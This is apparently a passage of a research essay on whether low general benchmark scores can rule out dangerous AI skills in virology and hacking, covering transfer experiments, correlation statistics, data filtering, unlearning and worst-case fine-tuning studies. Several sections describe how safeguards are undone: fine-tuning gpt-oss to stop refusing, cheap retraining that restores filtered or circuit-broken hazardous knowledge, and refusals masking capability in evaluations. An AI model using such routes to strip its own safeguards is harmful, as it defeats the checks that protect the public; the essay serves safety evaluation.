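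Burnham finds a small sign of the contingent world in the variation that remains after removing the general component. Models scored high on the next component if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that fitted it least were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this had not made its models equally good at mathematics.

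This second component was only borderline significant, so Burnham treats it as weak evidence. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data seems to be stronger evidence, since they would have little reason to buy data for each industry if training in one field improved all the others, though they might still buy it to improve faster even if skills transferred well. A more direct test is to train a model in one field and measure how its scores in other fields change.

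### Mathematics training and other skills

Many researchers ran this experiment in 2025 and 2026, usually training the model on mathematics. They mainly used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

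In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of the models that were good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. Whether the gains carried over seemed to depend more on the training method than on the model's size or design, so the team used two training methods on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with the same mathematics problems.

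Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the model's science and coding as well as its mathematics. Its score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the science score almost as much, to 55.9%, but lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. People rarely lose other skills when they study mathematics, but models often do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

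On its own, the reinforcement-learning result looks like good evidence for the deep world. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 48,000 problems from the same collection and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
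|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Healthcare questions (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Qwen improved at science, planning and tool use while Gemma got worse, even though both had trained on identical problems. This may be partly because Gemma improved little at mathematics itself, so it had little to carry over to other skills. Gemma had also already learned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen was a base model, so some of Qwen's gains may have come from learning how to answer a question properly, which would help on any test.

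Scores on the healthcare questions hardly changed in either model. These questions depend heavily on medical knowledge, which a model can't get from mathematics problems. A skill like virology also depends on specialised knowledge, so the small change in healthcare scores is probably a better guide to it than the larger gains in planning.

### Which habits carry over

Results from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, suggest that the effect of mathematics training on other kinds of reasoning may depend on the worked answers used. After they trained a model on mathematics problems with short worked answers, its scores fell on six of eight tests of other kinds of reasoning. They also tested LIMO, a model that other researchers had trained on 817 mathematics problems with long answers that included checking steps and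 correcting mistakes. LIMO scored higher than the model it came from on every test of other kinds of reasoning. Its score was 73.1%, up from 65.4%, on a logical reasoning test called LogiQA, and 44.5%, up from 26.4%, on a set of logic puzzles.

LIMO's answers on LogiQA were also more than five times as long as the original model's. It had apparently learned to spend longer on problems and check its work, and it did this whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on a similar model, s1.1, which had learned from 1,000 mostly mathematical problems. They had another AI system shorten the worked answers in its training set, then trained a new version on the same questions with the shorter answers. The new version scored 59.6% on LogiQA, below the 65.4% scored by the model with neither kind of training.

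This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, because the habit of checking each step helps solve both equations and logic puzzles.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by comparing the methods that Qwen used before and after training. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version, and had another AI model sort the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training mostly made the model use some of its existing methods more often, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. They argue that training in one field helps in another when the methods it reinforces also work there, and does harm when those methods displace others that the second field needs.

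Qwen's tool-use score fell after mathematics training, and one test question shows how a habit can lower the score. When asked to look up facts about axolotls, the original model sent one correct request and stopped. The retrained model sent the same request, but then made up the next steps of the conversation and repeated the request, so the test marked it wrong.

### New ability or better elicitation

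Training may raise a model's scores by bringing out abilities it already had rather than teaching it new ones. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever field it had trained in. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on chat is unlikely to have taught the models much mathematics, so they probably knew it already.

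Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this by giving the models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, mathematics training roughly doubled Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 competition, from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model without this training solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 83.3% for the trained one. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but hadn't increased the number it could solve given many attempts.

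This wasn't true of every task. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. But where training only improves elicitation, several scores rising together is weak evidence that they depend on one ability. The model may already have had each skill separately and learned a better way of answering that revealed them all.

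### Fields that need their own training

Training in other fields helped some fields much less than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of two sizes on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science when they trained in other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do, and answering questions about tables only when they trained on that particular kind of problem.

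Cheng, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. The models had already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could bring out those skills. They had seen much less of the other three, so they had to learn those skills during the further training. *When Domains Interact* likewise found that performance on its logic problems and puzzles improved mainly with training on problems of the same kind.

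Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a statistically guaranteed minimum accuracy for a model trained in one field and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points. Training on other fields never raised the minimum for SQL to 13%.

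Results for the same pair of fields sometimes conflict. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematics training left coding and science scores almost unchanged and made the largest models worse at a logic puzzle. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports some of the widest transfer, with training on algorithms raising algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. However, these three fields are closely related and all involve following exact procedures.

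Burnham's deep and contingent explanations each fit only part of this evidence. Habits such as checking one's work spread across subjects and can raise many scores at once, as the deep explanation predicts. Knowledge and unfamiliar kinds of task mostly need their own training, which fits the contingent explanation. Training in one skill also seems to improve others more in models than in people, whose performance on other tests barely changed after training in chess or music. But this comparison is uneven, because many of these models were still learning how to answer questions, whereas people who take up chess already know how to sit an exam.

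These experiments are only a rough guide to dangerous skills. The Huan team, the Zhou team and both Cheng teams used models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by leading developers' standards. None of the four teams trained a model in virology or software exploitation. Most asked whether mathematics training improves other skills, whereas a safety evaluator would want to know whether specialised training in a dangerous field affects mathematics scores.

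If the explanation based on pre-training is right, it suggests that some parts of a dangerous skill track general capability more closely than others. Textbook virology is widely available, so larger models trained on a broad mix of text will probably learn more of it, and the WMDP correlations are consistent with that. Tacit laboratory knowledge, which people rarely write down, is more like the fields that models had hardly seen in pre-training, where performance depended on whether someone had trained the model on that kind of problem.

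## How strong must a correlation be before a low score rules a skill out?

To work out from a correlation how many models with low general scores are dangerous, a developer has to assume how the scores are distributed. The usual starting assumption is that general scores and scores on the dangerous skill both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

### Two scores on a bell curve

Let G be the general score and D the dangerous skill, as before, but now standardise both. A value of 0 is the average across models, and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above it. Let r be the correlation between them. If G and D are jointly normal, models that share the same general score still differ in dangerous skill, and their values of D follow a bell curve of their own:

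mean of D = r × G

standard deviation of D = √(1 − r²)

Lancaster University's *Conditional Distributions* derives both formulas. The first gives the best guess about D, which is the general score moved part of the way back to the average. The second gives the spread around that guess. The spread is 1 when r = 0, because the general score then carries no information about D, and 0 when r = 1. It shrinks slowly in between and is still 0.68 at r = 0.73.

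The textbook chapter *Joint Normal Distributions* gives an example in which students' mathematics and reading scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, correlate at 0.7. Reading scores average 610, with a standard deviation of 70. Students who score one standard deviation below average in mathematics have a predicted reading score of 561, with a standard deviation of 50. About one in six of these students would still score above the overall average in reading.

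### An average model and a high threshold

As an illustration, suppose a model's general score is exactly average, and assume that danger begins two standard deviations above the average of D.

If we don't know the model's general score, the chance that it is dangerous is 2.3%, the share of a bell curve more than two standard deviations above its centre. If we then learn that G = 0, the best guess for D is still 0, but its standard deviation shrinks. At r = 0.31, the estimate by Sackett and colleagues for general ability and job performance in people, the standard deviation falls to 0.95. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 0.95 = 2.1 standard deviations away, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 1.8%. At r = 0.73, the median correlation Epoch AI found between language-model benchmarks, the threshold is 2.9 standard deviations away and the chance is 0.17%, or about 1 in 580.

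The human correlation therefore rules out almost nothing, while the language-model correlation cuts the risk to about a thirteenth. A lower general score cuts it further:

| General score | Chance of danger at r = 0.31 | Chance of danger at r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 1.8% | 0.17% |
| One standard deviation below average | 0.8% | 0.003% |

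A developer who cleared every model with a below-average general score would miss 22% of the dangerous models at r = 0.31 and 0.8% at r = 0.73.

The same formulas give the correlation a developer would need. For an average model to have at most a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, r must be at least 0.51. The minimum rises to 0.76 for a 1 in 1,000 chance, 0.84 for 1 in 10,000, and 0.91 for one in a million. These are high correlations for two different tests. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two admissions tests designed to measure much the same thing. Even a correlation of 0.815 would leave a chance of about 1 in 3,600 that an average model is dangerous.

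### How well anyone knows r

The figure of 0.73 comes from ordinary benchmarks, and some pairs had only five models in common. The correlation between a general score and a particular dangerous skill could be quite different. Kearns compared models on 19 reasoning tasks. The highest correlation was 0.93, between two tasks about recalling details from lists, and the lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle. In the example, a correlation of 0.11 leaves the chance of danger at 2.2%, while one of 0.93 reduces it to less than one in ten million.

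Small samples give imprecise estimates of r, even for a single pair of tests. *FUSE* (2026) measured twelve models' hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and how well the models resisted harmful requests. The two rankings correlated at 0.557, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.88. Neither measure is a general score, but a developer who estimated r from twelve models would face similar uncertainty. As r rises across that interval, the chance that the average model is dangerous falls from 2.3% to 0.002%.

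### A thousand models

A regulator would apply the same rule to many models, so even a 0.17% chance that each one is dangerous adds up. Suppose 1,000 models all have average general scores, and each one's dangerous skill departs from the prediction independently of the others. The chance that none is dangerous is 0.9983^1000, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 82%. To bring that below 1%, each model's chance would have to be about 1 in 100,000, which requires a correlation of 0.88.

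Real models are not fully independent, because developers build many of them from the same few base models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, an analysis of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, treats the base model as a common influence that researchers must control for. Suppose the 1,000 models came from ten base models, with 100 models in each family, and either all the models in a family had the dangerous skill or none did. The chance of at least one dangerous model would fall to 1.7%, but if there were any, there would be at least 100. The expected number of dangerous models would still be 1.7.

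### Heavy tails

Extreme cases are very rare in a bell curve, so statisticians often use the t distribution instead when data contain more outliers. It has a number called the degrees of freedom, written ν, and a smaller ν makes outliers more common.

If G and D jointly follow a t distribution, the formula for the mean of D still holds, but the spread of D now depends on the general score. Ding (2016) proves in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* that the square of the spread is multiplied by (ν + G²) ÷ (ν + 1), where G is measured in units of the distribution's scale parameter, not standard deviations. With ν = 5, this factor is 0.83 for an average model and 1.94 for a model two standard deviations below average. The table keeps r at 0.73 and the threshold at two standard deviations.

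| General score | Chance of danger, normal | Chance of danger, t with ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| One standard deviation below | 0.003% | 0.14% |
| Two standard deviations below | 0.00002% | 0.17% |

The change is modest for an average model but very large for a weak one, and beyond a certain point a lower general score is no longer reassuring. This is because an extreme score on one test in this distribution is a sign that the model is unusual, as a biological design tool could be, and its other scores may also be far from the prediction in either direction.

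It is hard to tell from data whether real models follow a bell curve, a t distribution or something else, because the distributions differ most in the rarest cases, and a sample of a few dozen models will contain hardly any of those.

### Errors in the general score

A model's measured score also differs from its true ability. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that two identical runs over 20 test cases differed by 5.6 percentage points in accuracy. An automated judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with its randomness setting at zero. On another benchmark, the measured gap between two setups varied by a median of 14.4 points across identical re-runs, and by 32.7 points at worst.

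*Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that a model's score also varies with the random numbers that training starts from, the order of the training data and exactly when training stops. The effect of stopping time is the easiest to measure, because a developer can test several versions saved near the end of a single training run. The paper found that variation among those versions was a good indicator of the variation from the other two sources.

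Random noise in general scores weakens the correlation. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in those scores, r is multiplied by √0.8, which lowers it from 0.73 to 0.65, and the chance that the average model is dangerous rises from 0.17% to 0.41%. Published correlations already include the noise in the tests behind them, so this correction applies only if the new model's test is noisier than the original tests, for example because it uses a shortened benchmark.

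Poor elicitation is worse, because it always pushes the score down. If clumsy prompting gives a model an average score when its true general score is one standard deviation higher, the model's chance of being dangerous is 3.2%, about eighteen times what the developer calculates. Averaging over more runs won't reveal the mistake if every run uses the same prompts.

### Scale as a common cause

These calculations assume that the new model is drawn from the same population as the models used to estimate r. Whether that assumption holds depends on why the two scores are correlated.

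When two things are correlated and neither causes the other, the natural explanation is that something else causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* sets out Hans Reichenbach's formal version of this idea. The common cause "screens off" the correlation, meaning the two things are uncorrelated among cases where the common cause is the same.

For language models, the obvious candidate for a common cause is scale, meaning the size of the model and the amount of computation used to train it. A causal diagram would have one arrow from scale to G and another from scale to D, with no arrow between G and D. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) makes a similar assumption in its equations. In them, every benchmark score derives from a small set of shared capabilities that rise in proportion to the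 logarithm of training compute, and families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

Kearns's data partly support this. The average correlation among the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size could explain. In the worked example, that drop would raise the chance of danger from 0.5% to 1.1%. Size can't fully explain the correlation, since a moderate one remained. Developers also differ in the quality of their data and methods, and better data and methods could raise many scores at once.

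When two things are correlated because they share a cause, changing one of them directly can make the other a poor guide to it. For example, two tomato plants in the same greenhouse both grow tall in a warm year and stay short in a cold one, so a gardener can estimate one plant's height from the other's. If the gardener then fertilises only the second plant, the first plant's height is no longer a good guide to the second's. Decades of closely matched heights would not change this, because they all come from years without fertiliser.

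Specialised training does the same to D. Suppose it raises the average model's dangerous skill by 1.5 standard deviations without changing its general score. The best guess for D is now 1.5, half a standard deviation below the threshold. The chance that the model is dangerous rises from 0.17% to about 23%, although the published correlation is unchanged.

A stronger correlation helps little here. Even at r = 0.91, the figure that Ren and colleagues found for hazardous-biology questions, a model would have an 11% chance of being dangerous after specialised training. The correlation would have to be 0.987 to reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. A lower general score doesn't solve the problem either. At r = 0.73, a specialised model one standard deviation below average would have a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than the 2.3% for an ordinary model that nobody has tested.

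A few specialised models could also be present in the data without much effect on r. Suppose 5% of models have had this training. The correlation across the population would drop only from 0.73 to 0.69. But the chance that a model with an average general score is dangerous would be 1.3%, almost eight times as high as before, and specialised models would account for nearly nine in ten of the dangerous ones. In such a population, the share of models with specialised training matters far more than the precise value of r.

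The argument holds even if G causally contributes to D. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* concludes that general problem-solving ability contributes to instruction-following, which in turn contributes to mathematical reasoning. If general ability contributes to dangerous skill in the same way, raising G would raise D, but training D directly would leave G unchanged unless the training produced far transfer. A low general score would therefore be reassuring only if such transfer occurred or if D required G.

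Both the threshold and the figure of 1.5 standard deviations are assumptions. Only experiments on real models can show how much training changes a dangerous skill and whether general scores change with it.

### No successes in n trials

A developer can avoid relying on r by testing the dangerous skill directly. If the model fails every time, a simple calculation limits how often it could succeed. Let p be the model's true success rate and n the number of independent attempts. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for side effects in medical trials, the solution is:

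p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every one of n attempts, and n is more than about 30, its success rate is probably below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails 100 tasks out of 100 probably has a success rate below 3%, and one that fails 300 out of 300 probably has a rate below 1%.

For a dangerous skill, a 3% success rate may be far too high, because someone who can recognise a correct answer may be able to keep asking until one appears. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A model that fails all 100 test attempts could therefore still be one that would probably succeed within the next 100. Users of a popular model make far more attempts than any tester can. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolating from small tests to deployments with billions of queries, but its forecasts depend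 on the test queries resembling the later ones.

The rule of three also assumes that the n tasks are random draws from a pool, and it limits the success rate only for that pool. A hundred failures on questions about published virology do not limit a model's success rate at diagnosing a failed cell culture from a photograph, because that task was not in the pool. Attackers will tend to choose the tasks where the model is most useful. The attempts must also be independent, and a hundred rewordings of a single question are closer to one trial than to a hundred.

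Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For a language model, thoroughness depends largely on how well the testers draw out its abilities. If their methods produce only half as many successes as a skilled user would get, 100 failures put an upper limit of about 6% on that user's success rate, rather than 3%.

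To confirm the figure of 0.17% without assuming a bell curve, testers would need, by the same rule, to test about 1,750 models with average general scores thoroughly for the dangerous skill and find it in none of them. The result would apply only to other models from the same pool. It would not cover a model with specialised training unless the 1,750 had included enough models like it.

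## Can a dangerous skill change while general scores stay the same?

The estimate for specialised models assumed that training could raise a dangerous skill by 1.5 standard deviations and leave the general score unchanged. Researchers can test this assumption by training two models the same way, except that only one sees the text that teaches the skill. They can also take a finished model and train it further in a single field. The first method gives a cleaner comparison, but a developer or attacker who wanted a specialised model would usually start from a finished one.

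### A model that never read the dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and worked instructions. The baseline model trained on everything. Before training the others, the team removed text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons.

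To build the filters, the team took the 24,453 papers behind WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and used another AI model to extract specialist terms from about 15,000 of them. The final list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed any document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the later documents. The weak filter treated web pages the same way. For the later documents, it passed suspicious ones to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 5%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

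WMDP's questions needed fixing before they could measure a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and three other AI models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. The team dropped those questions, which left 868. It also made a harder version, in which the model is given the options separately and the team checks which one it rates most probable. Guessing scores 25% on either test.

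| Test | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
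| Average of the four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, and their lead over guessing was roughly half the baseline's when the options were shown. Their average general scores barely changed. The weakly filtered model's average was slightly higher than the baseline's, so ranking the models by general score would have put one of those that scored lowest on hazardous biology at the top.

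The filtered models might have done badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, the team trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that touched on the hazardous biology. Both gained about two points on the hazardous questions, so the gap stayed at about ten points.

The models differed in little except their training text, so the experiment shows that the text caused the difference. Ren and colleagues had found correlations of about 0.9 between general scores and WMDP biology scores, but most of the developers of the models they studied had not tried to separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues separated them using a list of keywords, which required less than 1% as much computation as training.

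None of these models was close to dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, scores 65% on the same 868 questions, which test facts, not the ability to carry out a project. The experiment also lowered the skill rather than raising it. The team had added extra scientific papers to the last stage of training to raise the baseline's WMDP score, but it still fell well short of Llama's. The table therefore doesn't show that extra data could push a model's biology far above that of other models with the same general score, or that adding data to a finished model works as cleanly as leaving it out.

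### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the hazardous papers, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens. The models resisted substantially throughout, and the team estimates that they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

Those earlier safeguards include unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The team used a related method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material. On ordinary tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering and lowered general scores just as little. The team then trained both kinds of model on harmless Wikipedia text. The filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not increase, but circuit breaking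 quickly stopped working.

Circuit breaking had therefore hidden much of the model's knowledge without removing it. A tester who gave both models a biology exam without further training could have judged both safe, even though the circuit-broken model needed only a few hours of harmless training to use the facts that the other model lacked.

Filtering has a different weakness, which is that filtered models can still read and apply facts they lack when someone supplies them. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit-broken models did badly even with the summary, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's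 help. That limits how much the model adds, though less so if it saves the person a long search.

How easily a skill can be removed without affecting others probably depends on the skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) attempts a more precise removal than O'Brien's, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Software exploitation may be harder to remove than virology, because much of it is ordinary programming used for a different purpose.

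Developers can also confine the unwanted knowledge to a chosen part of the model during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that its version of this method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the method has the further advantage of producing two models from one training run, one with the dual-use skill for trusted users and one without it. If the method works as intended, the two models will score almost the same on general tests.

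### Three hundred million tokens against one third

For a given model, the computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The attempt to restore the biology therefore used about 0.05% of the original computation:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.0005

Under its policy, Microsoft repeats its general screen after fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning used more than one third of the original computation. For this model, one third would be about 183 billion tokens, some 600 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. One pass through their 24,453 papers comes to about 150 million tokens, so reaching the threshold without repeating text would take around 29 million similar papers. Somebody fine-tuning a model in one narrow field would run out of new text long before that.

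One point in the trigger's favour is that the round of training it would have missed did not fully restore the knowledge. But that result only suggests that full recovery takes more than 0.05% with those papers and that method, and the trigger would also miss any training between 0.05% and 33%.

Computing costs are unlikely to stop anyone. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of recovering the lost knowledge at about $50, the price of one such run, but O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to that point, so the real cost is probably higher. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the larger obstacle. WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

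### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger model that anyone can download, after first trying to add dangerous skills to it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

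The biology version improved greatly on some tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built extra training data for that weakness. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, on one test and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

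Most of this gain came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The training mainly brought out what the model already knew or could look up, so the gain is weaker evidence of a new skill than it appears. This hardly matters for a safety decision, because people can use a skill whether training created it or revealed it.

Training on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions hardly improved the hacking version. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It solved none of five simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so training could not raise the score by removing refusals. Browsing rarely helped either. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. An attacker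 searching public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology after both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests. Halving the data therefore seems to have had much less effect than O'Brien's near-complete removal. This may be because many documents repeat the same facts, so a model can learn them from half the copies.

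OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

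OpenAI also limited the kind of attacker it considered. METR notes that this excluded, for example, a biology start-up that does major retraining and releases the result for others to build on. Such a company would have no harmful intent and much better data than most attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, and that putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the model's skill further.

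### A hacking specialist and its general base

A year later, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it came from. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6-Cyber further training in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced it for approved security researchers.

| Task | Better model |
|---|---|
| Turning a known vulnerability into a working attack | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
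| Finding new vulnerabilities and judging how serious they are | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding vulnerabilities from an open-ended request and writing a full report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A harder exploitation task, with more defences in place | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI attributes the third result to the specialist's shorter reports. On the fourth task, the gap narrowed when both models could take twice as many steps. OpenAI rated both models "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". Specialised training changed how well the model did particular tasks but not its official risk rating.

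The two models differed most in how often they refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while the general model completed 1.5%. A tester who mistook refusals for inability would have concluded that the general model could do almost none of this work, although it was better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at some of it.

The announcement gives no mathematics or science scores for the pair, so it doesn't show whether the extra training left general ability unchanged. A much smaller security model provides some evidence. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives its model 82.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 82.2% for a comparison model, and 79.9% against 82.3% on a coding test. In a general evaluation, it would have looked like an ordinary model of its size.

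General scores sometimes change too, however. The same model scored 62.6% on a test of following everyday instructions, while an earlier security model scored 33.1%. The newer model had also learned to reason at length, which tends to help in many subjects. Teaching a model only facts about security will probably change its general scores less than also teaching it to reason.

### Models that cannot take a general test

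Some AI systems have no general score. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described an experiment with drug-design software that normally avoids toxic molecules. They changed it to favour toxic molecules instead, and in less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and predicting that a molecule is toxic is far from producing a weapon. But the software could not answer history questions or solve equations, so no cutoff score on a general benchmark could sensibly have applied to it.

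Biological design models, which learn from genetic sequences or proteins rather than ordinary text, raise the same problem today. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools placed 13 in its highest category of concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that about 62% of the tools judged potentially dangerous in that assessment were fully open-source, so users could retrain them without permission.

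Some developers have responded by filtering their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, but other researchers later got around this by fine-tuning the model on such viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody had trained an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so nobody knew how much skill the filter had removed.

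Researchers trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. They used skill with all other proteins as the broad measure. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins and 0.232 for the others. For the models trained without viral data, it rose by 0.071 for viral proteins and 0.231 for the others. These models had the same broad skill but only about a third of the improvement on viral proteins.

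Maiwald and colleagues then trained filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Within 1.4 billion tokens, models of every size predicted viral sequences as well as their unfiltered counterparts. That is about 0.4% of the original training, or one seventy-fifth of Microsoft's trigger. The extra training cost less than $80 even for the largest model. In one of the larger models, the error on viral proteins fell by 0.36 to 0.44 units, while the error on other proteins, the broad measure, rose slightly, by 0.011 to 0.026.

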